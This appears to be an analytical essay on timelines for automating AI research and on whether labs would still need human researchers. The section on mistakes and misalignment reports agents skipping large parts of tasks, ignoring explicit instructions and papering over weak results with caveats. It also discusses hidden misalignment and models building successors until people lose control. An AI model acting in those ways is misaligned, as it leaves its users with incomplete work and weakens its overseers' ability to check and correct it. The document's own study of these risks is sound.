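| AC | Greenblatt | April 2026* | About 2030 | Would have been 2027 if he had believed Anthropic staff's reported uplift of 4 |
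| Parity at AI research | Greenblatt | Spring 2026* | 30% by the end of 2028 | Expected TED-AI about 1.75 years later |
| Parity at AI research | Cotra | April 2026* | Perhaps a couple of years after adequacy | Rough guess |
| Full automation of AI research | Greenblatt | Spring 2026* | Perhaps 26% by the end of 2028 | Losing all staff would slow progress by about 5% |
| SAR | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
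| SAR | Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Slower if labs or governments limit progress |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | October 2025*, repeated September 2026* | March 2028 | Company target; would work under human supervision |
| Powerful AI | Anthropic | March 2025* | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields |
| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
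| AI better than any human expert | Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Over 50% before 2029 | Through AI improving itself |
| AI better than any human expert | Erdil | November 2026 | About 20% before 2029 | Through AI improving itself |
| Full automation | Erdil | November 2026 | 2040 (median) | A broader milestone than automating research |
| Superintelligence | Cotra | November 2026 | Within a year | A "naive extrapolation" in which the acceleration compounds |

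In the AC rows, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 10th percentiles are only five months apart, but their 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. Lifland left a 10% chance that no AC would exist by October 2070. Halstead thought the group's model was too confident, so he cut its probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

Several of the older dates are now out of date. Any SAR also qualifies as an AC, so Lifland and Halstead can't both expect a SAR in 2027 and keep their August medians for the AC. In spring, Cotra guessed that parity would come around 2030, but by November she thought that METR's report, taken naively, pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

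### The case against 2027

Tadepalli made the most detailed objection to the new dates in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). He pointed out that METR studied the automation of AI research, not what would follow from it. Many people who expect slow progress think AI will get stuck between SAR and TED-AI because labs can't collect enough data about other kinds of work. METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds. This seems right, and it makes the 35% to 65% forecast for TED-AI less secure than the forecast for SAR.

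Tadepalli also withdrew part of his own earlier analysis, which had shown that a sevenfold uplift for researchers could explain most of Anthropic's acceleration. He had since worked out that such an uplift would imply Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its frontier models, and he doubted its staff would agree with that.

His figure matches a model in which a lab's research labor grows with the square root of its headcount, because people working in parallel duplicate and delay each other's work. Under this model, making everyone seven times as fast has the same effect as having 49 times as many people, and a lab that lost 98% of its staff would have about one person in 49 left.

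OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade. As Tadepalli reads the results, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same square-root rule, that implies an uplift of about 1.3 (the square root of 1/0.6).

This question is close to the one that defines parity, and the answer, 40% of the staff, is far short of all of them. That answer understates how much AI helps in total, because the researchers were comparing today's AI with an earlier model that already helped them, while parity compares it with the AI of 2020. It is still hard to reconcile with an uplift anywhere near the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported.

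Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence. In the six months to November, its public models went from far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI to competitive with them. If better internal AI now decided which lab progresses fastest, a lab with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. He acknowledged that DeepMind's internal models might still be worse.

### The labs' own target dates

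OpenAI says it met its first target on time. In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. Altman repeated the claim at a company event three weeks later, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*.

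The announcement defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Defining a target when you declare success makes it easier to hit, and this definition doesn't say how often the system must succeed. In OpenAI's November figures, reported by Udinmwen, its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. These figures don't refute the claim, because an intern who failed more than half of such tasks alone could still be useful under a researcher's direction. It seems fair to count the target as met, but it was a modest one.

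The target for March 2028 may also be more modest than it sounds. OpenAI now describes the automated researcher as working under human supervision, and in September it reported that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI could therefore meet its target on time and still need research staff to make those decisions.

Anthropic made a bolder prediction, that powerful AI would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. The term "powerful AI" comes from an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt thought the prediction was unlikely to come true. He gave Anthropic some credit for making it, but wished it had been more precise and had included intermediate predictions that people could check.

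Anthropic's prediction for early 2027 has a few months left. In September 2026, the company still rated its Mythos 5.1 model well below its own researchers and engineers. Its models would have to improve very substantially by early 2027 for the prediction to come true on time, though it could be off by only a year or so if the AI Futures Project's forecast for TED-AI is right.

### Surveys and short-range forecasts

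Surveys include people outside the small group that publishes detailed forecasts, but they go out of date quickly. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047 if science continued undisturbed. They answered before labs had released reasoning models or useful coding agents, so 2047 is a poor guide to what researchers would say now.

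Shorter forecasts are more useful for judging forecasters because their dates have already passed. Respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by the end of 2025. The best score was 81%, according to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). The respondents also predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned.

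Individual forecasters have also both overestimated and underestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached little more than two hours. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in September.

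### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

*AI 2027* described AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, but its authors' median dates were later. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication. Other authors' medians extended into the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

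Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set their story, *AI 2027*, in that year because it was the most likely one, as they explained in a note added later. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median comes later than its most likely year. Newspapers compared the old most likely year with new medians, which made the project's next revision look larger than it was. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) corrected this comparison in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

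| Update | What changed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Model's date for full coding automation moved about 3 to 5 years later | New model |
| April 2026 | AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland) | New evidence |
| August 2026 | AC moved from mid-2028 to November 2027 (Kokotajlo) and from mid-2030 to January 2030 (Lifland) | New methods, some new evidence |
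| November 2026 | SAR moved from an even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) to likely in 2027 (all authors) | New evidence |

The AI Futures Project attributed much of the delay in December 2025 to its new model's lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it had fully automated coding. The delay did not come from bad news about AI. The group also switched its main coding milestone from the superhuman coder to the AC, which is somewhat easier to reach. That alone should have made the date a little earlier, so the delay would probably have been slightly longer if the milestone had stayed the same. The forecasters' own opinions changed less than their model did. Lifland had earlier expected a superhuman coder in 2030, later than the model's date, and his first median for an AC was early 2032.

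In April 2026, by contrast, the AI Futures Project kept its model and changed the inputs. METR had published a larger set of tasks, and new models had continued the faster trend that began in 2024. In response, Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time and lowered the time horizon required for an AC. If the doubling time is constant and the starting point is Opus 4.6's horizon, the first change brings the AC forward by about 18 months and the second by another six. His date moved by less than the total because doubling times in his model already shrink over time. He based the lower requirement on judgment rather than a measurement of what a lab needs.

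The August update changed the methods more than the dates. It used uplift and revenue as well as time horizons, and Lifland and colleagues described their timelines as only slightly shorter. In November, the new evidence was METR's report. The group also changed its headline milestone from the AC to the harder SAR, so comparing only the headline dates misses some of the change in the forecasts.

After 19 months of revisions, the project's dates are back near those in *AI 2027*. Within a year, three of the project's updates moved a headline date by roughly a year or more. Another update of that size, in either direction, would not be surprising.

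### Grading *AI 2027*

The project also checks the scenario itself against events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on its quantitative predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The simplest way to calculate such a score is

pace = time the scenario took to reach a value / time reality took to reach it

OpenAI's market value, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, a company reached $500 billion in June, while OpenAI reached it in October. The increase took about six months instead of two, or about a third of the scenario's pace.

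The scenario expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. Other predictions were much more accurate. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Compute grew mostly on schedule, though Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that any company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025.

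Some of the differences between the parts come from errors and revisions in the forecast more than from AI progress. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, because that curve contained an error. AI's effect on the speed of research was far behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario, so a larger increase was needed to match the forecast.

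The overall score also depends on the averaging method. Giving each category of prediction equal weight produced 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions produced 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. They had more data by then but had also dropped the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and compute in late 2025, so the two scores cover different sets of predictions. They considered their prediction about public awareness of AI their biggest error. The scenario's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had held up very well, but its account of China pooling its AI projects in mid-2026 had not.

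Stretching the rest of the scenario to match a slower pace gives a date for each milestone. The scenario reaches full coding automation around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 32 months, until December 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. At 75%, coding automation would come in mid-2027. Kokotajlo moved his August forecast for the AC one month earlier in response.

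The calculation assumes that progress will continue at the same fraction of the scenario's speed. Revenue and benchmark scores are weak evidence for that, because progress in the scenario accelerates once AI starts to speed up research. That speedup was furthest behind schedule, so 65% could have been too high for later progress.

METR's report then reversed the assessment. According to 凤凰网, the project's reconstruction of the scenario has AI speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 in about April 2027. The project's estimate of the actual speedup was already 1.7 for early November 2026. On this measure, where the scenario had previously looked worst, 24 months of predicted progress had taken 19 months, about 1.3 times the predicted pace. AI's contribution may have grown very quickly after August, the earlier estimates may have been too low, or METR's central estimate may be too high.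 How accurate the scenario looks depends heavily on which measure is trusted. It looked too fast in summer, when actual progress was running at about 75% of its pace, and too slow in autumn, when actual progress was five months ahead of it.

Naam found a much larger error when comparing the scenario with OpenAI's and Google's measurements on their own work. By Naam's calculation, the scenario implied task lengths at 80% success more than 100 times those the labs measured. The forecast was for METR's tasks, and it did well on those, so the gap is more a reason not to read it as a forecast of what AI can do at a lab than evidence that it failed.

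### What the dates assume

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. Before then, it was unclear whether the dates allowed for slowdowns. Lifland and colleagues admitted that their published documents implied they did, but said that the group hadn't thought much about it and that some members had explicitly assumed no slowdowns.

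The forecasts assume no slowdown, so the overall chance of a SAR existing by the end of 2027 also depends on how likely a slowdown is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a SAR in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. The forecasters are also trying to make a slowdown more likely. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they succeeded, their dates would pass without a SAR, but their forecast would not have been wrong, because it applies only if there is no slowdown.

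The forecasters may also have misjudged ordinary shortages, which the term "technically feasible" does not rule out. Their model assumes that the supply of training data improves in proportion to algorithms, and Lifland moved his forecast later partly because he doubted this.

### How many independent opinions are there?

The forecasters in the table talk to one another a lot. In August, Kokotajlo based his estimate of current uplift partly on a private estimate from Greenblatt, and lengthened his doubling time out of respect for Greenblatt's and Lifland's impressions. Greenblatt had thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion in his post on Anthropic's prediction. In her November analysis, Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with the modeling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. She also works at METR, whose data all of them use.

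Discussion like this catches mistakes, which is one reason to take the forecasts seriously. But it also means that Cotra, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project all moving in the same direction is weaker evidence than if three forecasters who didn't talk to each other had done so. If METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is too high, all of them will probably be wrong. Even Tadepalli, who rejects the 2027 dates, used Greenblatt's model to argue against them.

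People at the labs are a partly separate source of predictions, since they see internal models that outsiders don't. But the AI Futures Project's dates already take some of their opinions into account. In April, the project gave a little weight to company researchers who kept predicting, in public and in private, that automated AI research would come sooner than the project expected. Adding the labs' predictions to the project's dates therefore counts some of the same opinions twice.

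## What could keep people necessary after AI matches them at research?

AI could equal a lab's researchers overall and still be far worse than they are at one essential part of the work. Forecasters usually discuss this possibility in terms of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a process becomes when only part of it speeds up:

speedup = 1 / (u + (1 − u)/k)

Here u is the share of the original time that goes to work nobody can speed up, and k is the factor by which everything else gets faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and 10 of them go to work that AI can't speed up. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days. At a hundred times as fast, it takes 10.9 days. Even if AI does the rest instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so AI can make it at most ten times as fast.

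Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) apply the law to AI research in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They warn that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speedup in the parts that suit AI would only slightly raise the overall pace. That is true only if a large share of the work stays at its old speed. If 10% does, a hundredfold speedup of the rest makes the whole about nine times as fast. The gain falls below twofold only if at least about half of the work stays at its old speed.

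### Newman's objection to *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (Newman, 2025), Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute for AI used the law to argue that *AI 2027* leaves almost no room for work that AI fails to speed up. He added up the forecasters' estimates of how long people without AI would need to get from the AI of early 2025 to superintelligence, and the total was well over a century. The forecasters fitted that work into a few years by assuming that AI would speed up research 5-fold at the superhuman coder, 25-fold at the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and eventually 2,000-fold. A 25-fold speedup is possible only if at most 4% of the work stays at its old speed, and a 2,000-fold speedup only if at most 0.05% does, or one hour in a working year.

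The forecasters had anticipated the objection. In their example, running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all, so Amdahl's law would limit the gain to twofold. But if AI also chose much better experiments, each one would yield more, and progress could more than double. Newman accepted that skill in one area can partly make up for slowness in another, but he doubted that it always would, because labs also collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check new models for safety. If AI gave little help with 10 activities out of 200, and those 10 made up 1% of the work, the speedup could not exceed 100-fold.

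In the comments on Newman's post, Ryan Greenblatt replied that the milestones already include the hardest task. *AI 2027*'s definition requires a SAR to outperform human researchers at any task that would otherwise hold up the work. A SAR would also run about 30 times as fast as a person, so even with only human-level skill at a task, it would finish in a thirtieth of the time. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed, but added that a SAR could be slightly worse than people at a few tasks.

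In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman (2025) then withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. He thought AI might take longer to reach milestones defined so broadly.

That seems the right way to settle the argument about *AI 2027*, but the AI Futures Project's looser definition from November 2026 compares only total output, so AI can meet it while doing some tasks badly if its speed on others makes up for them. AI must still be able to do every essential task to meet that definition, because otherwise it would produce nothing on its own. But it could do some tasks so badly that the lab would be worse off without its researchers.

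### Slower, or stopped?

Amdahl's law describes how fast a lab works with its staff, but it is a poor guide to how the lab would manage without them. Suppose that at three labs, AI does 90% of the original work instantly and people do the other 10% at their old speed. All three work ten times as fast as they did before AI, and then the people leave.

If a lab removes its people and AI can do their work but takes twice as long, the pace falls to five times the old one. If AI can't do their work, progress stops. If the people were only approving decisions that were already sound, the lab speeds up.

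Nobody could tell these labs apart by how fast they work while they still have their staff. Whether something keeps people necessary depends on how the lab would perform without them.

### Work that is hard to check

Much research lacks the quick, cheap checks that let labs train AI on a task and let agents fix their own mistakes.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research of this kind, using the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had six days, web access, $3,000 for model use and additional money for chips. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers.

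The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the researchers' own, then dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent.

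AI had more trouble fixing bad research than recognizing it. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings when they should have changed the research. Kapoor and Narayanan report that team members disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their early conclusions.

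Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have appeared since. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than Opus 4.8 on TasteVal, though the improvement may not carry over to questions without a clear score.

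The most impressive result in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) comes from a project whose results could be scored. Claude agents investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

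In Anthropic's comparison of next steps in research sessions, Claude did about as well as the researchers or better, but Anthropic chose moments just before a researcher went off course. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The two sets are biased in opposite directions, so neither result measures how often Claude would beat a researcher in ordinary work.

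Lifland gave a reason to expect this obstacle to disappear early. In a comment that Newman quotes, he argued that long coding projects are also hard to check, because nobody can easily score the decisions an agent makes along the way. An AI that could do months of coding would therefore already have overcome much of the difficulty of learning fuzzier skills. Greenblatt's experience in 2026 counts against this. His agents could do months of easily checked coding, but he told readers of Redwood Research that AI still had quite bad judgment in many fields.

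Anthropic instead argues that AI progress rarely depends on great insight. Ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If that is right, a lab whose AI had mediocre judgment would keep improving its models without people, but it would waste more experiments and probably miss the next big idea. It could fall far behind a rival that kept its best researchers.

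### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Experienced staff know things that were never written down, such as which old result was a mistake or why an odd setting in the training code has to stay as it is. An AI that had only the lab's files would have to rediscover them, sometimes by repeating the failures the staff learned from.

The evidence on how well AI copes with systems that nobody can explain is anecdotal. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. By testing one setting at a time, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option in about two hours, which would normally have taken two or three days. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years, partly because people struggle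 to keep so much unfamiliar material in mind. AI may therefore be better than a new employee at learning such systems.

Staff may also be losing some of this knowledge. Anthropic quotes one employee who had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing. If agents do the work, more of a lab's knowledge presumably ends up in the agents' records and less in people's heads.

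Knowledge from the largest training runs would be the hardest to replace. Claude could find the debugging option by trying many settings because each trial took little compute, but a lab can't reasonably repeat a run that uses most of its chips just to learn what its staff already knew. Losing that knowledge would probably cause a long, expensive delay, especially if everyone left at once rather than over a year or two. The loss would stop the work only if AI couldn't learn the same lessons itself.

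### Mistakes, misalignment and human review

Anthropic sees Amdahl's law in its own code review, which can't keep up with the code AI produces. People review AI's work partly because it contains ordinary mistakes and partly because AI can be *misaligned*, meaning it behaves in ways its developers didn't intend.

Misalignment is often mundane. When Greenblatt tried to automate safety research, Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a task. He reported in his Redwood Research post that this sort of misalignment still seriously reduced productivity. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ignored explicit instructions about how long to spend exploring and how long the paper could be.

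Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project suggested in August 2026 that "epistemics and alignment" might become the bottleneck for the automated coder. By epistemics he presumably meant how well AI judges what is true, including whether its own work is good. Weaknesses in both already reduce the speedup engineers get from AI, so the trend in that speedup already reflects them. If epistemics and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, and more technical skill can't make up for the weaknesses, the speedup will grow more slowly than forecasters expect. Halstead considered this plausible but gave no probability.

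AI can do some of the reviewing. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat website. People had missed all of those bugs, so the AI reviewer can catch some that people don't. The test doesn't show that the AI could replace human reviewers, because it didn't include the bugs that people had caught, and the AI might have missed some of those.

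More capable AI should make fewer ordinary mistakes, but it won't necessarily be more trustworthy. Narayanan, Kapoor and three people who co-wrote *AI 2027* agreed in a November 2025 joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that nobody has solved alignment and that current AI shouldn't have autonomous control of data centers or technology companies. They expected AI to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect.

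A lab that removed its human reviewers would keep working, and might well speed up at first, then lose time to errors that nobody had caught. Anthropic describes a worse possibility, in which misalignment compounds as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. Human review could therefore be necessary for safety long after AI can produce good research without it. But this need gives staff leverage only over leaders who take the danger seriously or have to answer to someone who does.

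### Experiments, chips and buildings

Even perfect researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. In his reply to Newman, Greenblatt said that a convincing case against very large speedups had to be about compute. He expected that a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times as fast, would speed up mathematics by more than a thousand times if it needs no compute. AI research might not speed up that much, because its experiments do need compute.

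Greenblatt also thought that far better judgment could make the same compute more than 100 times as useful. He guessed that a lab's best employee uses compute 10 times as well as its median one, then imagined an AI that exceeded the best employee by that factor twice over (10 × 10). The result depends heavily on the first guess, since the fourfold gap that Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in 2026 would make compute only 16 times as useful.

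Hiring more people doesn't relieve a shortage of compute, which slows a lab with or without human researchers. The shortage makes those researchers more valuable only if they waste less compute than AI does, which depends on their judgment.

Chips also depend on physical work, such as replacing failed hardware, building data centers, connecting them to the grid and running chip factories. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* acknowledges that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where it needs robots and refitted factories, but doesn't treat them as insurmountable. Anthropic thinks robotics might develop quickly once AI can improve itself.

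If all this work stopped, a lab could keep using the chips it had until too many failed, but it couldn't expand. Few of the people who do this work are the lab's own researchers. Builders and factory workers mostly work for other companies and rarely know what a lab is doing with its chips, so they would find it much harder than researchers to object to a particular decision by the lab's leaders.

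### What the milestones rule out

In a comment on Newman's post, Lifland said the SAR milestone should cover everything that researchers and engineers do to improve AI's research abilities, but mostly not work done by others, such as data collection. A lab with a SAR might therefore still need experts in medicine or law to write training examples and grade answers. Greenblatt doubted that labs would need such data in the end.

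Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would have top experts' skills, but it might still need time to learn the job, as a top expert would after joining a lab that everyone else had left. The testable version of TED-AI allows the AI three months to prepare.

Neither milestone requires AI to be trustworthy. Misalignment that ruined an AI's work would keep it from reaching either one, but a misaligned AI could reach both if its misalignment hadn't yet shown itself.

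| What might keep people necessary | If they left | At SAR | At TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that is hard to check | Slower progress and missed ideas | Can't stop the work, but could slow it | Gone by definition |
| Unwritten knowledge | A delay while AI relearns it | Could still cause a delay | Could still cause a delay, probably a shorter one |
| Ordinary AI mistakes | Errors accumulate | Can't stop the work, but could slow it | No worse than top experts' mistakes |
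| Hidden misalignment | Perhaps faster at first, but more dangerous | Remains | Remains |
| Limited experiment compute | Little change, unless AI wastes more of it | Remains | Remains |
| Physical work | No expansion, and existing chips gradually fail | Remains | Remains |

### Is AI slow to spread inside a lab?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, however quickly it improves. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that AI has its effects when people deploy it, which depends on products, habits, organizations and laws that take time to change. Many of these limits lie outside the technology, so AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. They point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

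If labs were also slow to adopt AI, people might keep their jobs there for years after AI could do them. The AI Futures Project argued that this concern applies much less to labs, because they face little regulation, understand AI very well and can use their latest models immediately. Anthropic's experience supports this. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026.

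When Narayanan debated Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he predicted that AI would affect the rest of the world gradually "no matter what happens inside AI companies". One of his reasons is that AI often has to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organizations. A lab is also a real organization, and every research session there gives its AI practice at the lab's own work. This suggests that AI will learn AI research sooner than jobs that labs can't observe.

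His other main reason, the consequences of errors, applies to part of a lab's work. Mistakes in most small experiments do little harm, so a lab can let agents run them. A mistake in the largest training run could waste months, so a lab might keep people in charge of such runs for some time after AI could manage them.

Labs also have to reorganize around AI, as other companies do. Anthropic says its employees now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Both camps in the Asterisk statement expected this kind of bottleneck. They said that until AI can do virtually everything that top people can, automating one part of research creates a bottleneck somewhere else, and progress speeds up, "but not dramatically so". A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which is about the largest speedup that still fits that description.

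In the debate, Cotra asked Narayanan what would change his mind, and gave the example of labs letting AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Anthropic had not gone that far by August 2026, when people still supervised all the research Claude led.

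## At which milestone could a lab carry on after losing its research staff?

If most of a lab's researchers and engineers resigned on the same day, its leaders would still have the models, chips, code and customers. Whether they could carry on would depend mainly on how well the models do research alone, but also on how fast rivals are moving and which people had left.

### What would stop, and what would slow

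No frontier lab has lost its research staff, so most of the table is inference. Only the second column reports sources' claims about AI working without people.

| Stage | What a source says | What would stop | What would slow | Who would be hardest to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Agents alone would get stuck within weeks (Cotra, April 2026) | Work on new models | Repairs to the service that customers use | Nearly everyone who runs large training jobs or chooses experiments |
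| Automated coder (AC) | A lab would rather lose its software engineers than stop using AI for coding (AI Futures Project) | Perhaps any research that needs good judgment | Coding, possibly by a lot | Research leads, and engineers who know the largest runs |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A lab would choose AI alone over the world's best researchers without AI (Lifland and colleagues) | Nothing for long | Research, possibly by half | A few people with unwritten knowledge, reviewers who look for misalignment, and office staff |
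| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work (Lifland and colleagues) | Nothing for long | Whatever the AI still has to learn about the lab | Technicians and suppliers |
| People add nothing to research | Removing people would raise output (Cotra) | Nothing | Nothing | Technicians and suppliers |

Models have improved a lot since April, but Cotra's judgment still seems roughly right. In August, Claude ran none of Anthropic's research without a person supervising it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects automation sooner than most forecasters, told Patel in November that AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, so presumably he doesn't think it has happened yet. A lab that lost everyone tomorrow could keep selling its existing models until something broke that its agents couldn't fix, but it probably wouldn't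 finish another frontier model.

Losing most of the staff is very different from losing all of them. Suppose 3% of the staff stay, about the share of OpenAI's employees who hadn't signed the November 2023 letter. Tadepalli's square-root rule for headcount puts research labor at about 17% of its old level. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 then puts the pace of software progress at 0.17^0.55, or about 38% of what it was. This estimate is almost certainly too optimistic, because the rule treats people as interchangeable. If neither the remaining 3% nor their agents can restart a stalled training run, the pace could be close to zero. Leaders who saw a walkout coming would try hardest to keep a small, well-chosen group.

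An AC would help the leaders less than its definition suggests. If the coding uplift were 20 by then, as Kokotajlo expected, a lab whose engineers left could lose up to 95% of its coding output (1 − 1/20) and its AI would still qualify as an AC. The actual loss would probably be much smaller, since an AI that sped up coding that much could presumably do nearly all of it alone. Losing the researchers would be a bigger problem, because an AC doesn't have to be good at choosing experiments.

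The SAR is the earliest of these milestones at which a mass departure could no longer stop the work. It could still slow the work a lot, as in the hypothetical lab whose output fell from 100 units a year to 45, so staff would keep some leverage over their leaders. This period might not last long. Cotra reasoned in April that reaching parity would be like having millions of AI researchers instead of thousands, and guessed that AI would go from parity to supremacy within another year.

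TED-AI would extend the same independence to the work of lawyers, buyers and accountants. The lab would still need people to build chips and power plants, work for which Cotra sets separate adequacy, parity and supremacy milestones. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI, discuss an extreme version of the test: whether AI could keep increasing its own numbers if every human died. Cotra thinks AI is close to being able to do this, while Lee thinks it may never be able to. A lab that has lost its researchers needs far less from AI, because electricians and chip factories will keep working for the lab as long as it pays them.

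### Why the answer depends on rivals

A 40% slowdown could ruin one lab but barely affect another. For example, suppose a lab makes 2.0 months of progress per calendar month with its staff and would make 1.2 without them. A month of progress here is the amount a lab used to make in a month before AI helped much. The lab's only rival makes 1.6, and the lab is 3 months of progress ahead.

With its staff, the lab gains 0.4 months of progress on its rival every month. If they leave, it loses 0.4 a month, so its lead is gone after 3/0.4, or 7.5 months. If v is the lab's pace without staff and r is the rival's pace, then as long as v is below r,

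months until the lead is gone = lead / (r − v)

The next table shows results for different values of v, assuming that the staff would return to the historical pace of 1.0 if they lost their AI. Parity is therefore at 1.0.

| Pace without staff | Milestone it corresponds to | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below adequacy | Gone in 1.9 months |
| 0.5 | Between adequacy and parity | Gone in 2.7 months |
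| 1.0 | Parity | Gone in 5 months |
| 1.2 | Somewhat beyond parity | Gone in 7.5 months |
| 1.5 | Cotra's full automation (25% slowdown) | Gone in 30 months |
| 1.6 | Slightly beyond that (20% slowdown) | Stays at 3 months |
| 1.9 | Greenblatt's full automation (5% slowdown) | Grows by 0.3 months each month |
| 2.0 | Supremacy | Grows by 0.4 months each month, as it would have with the staff |

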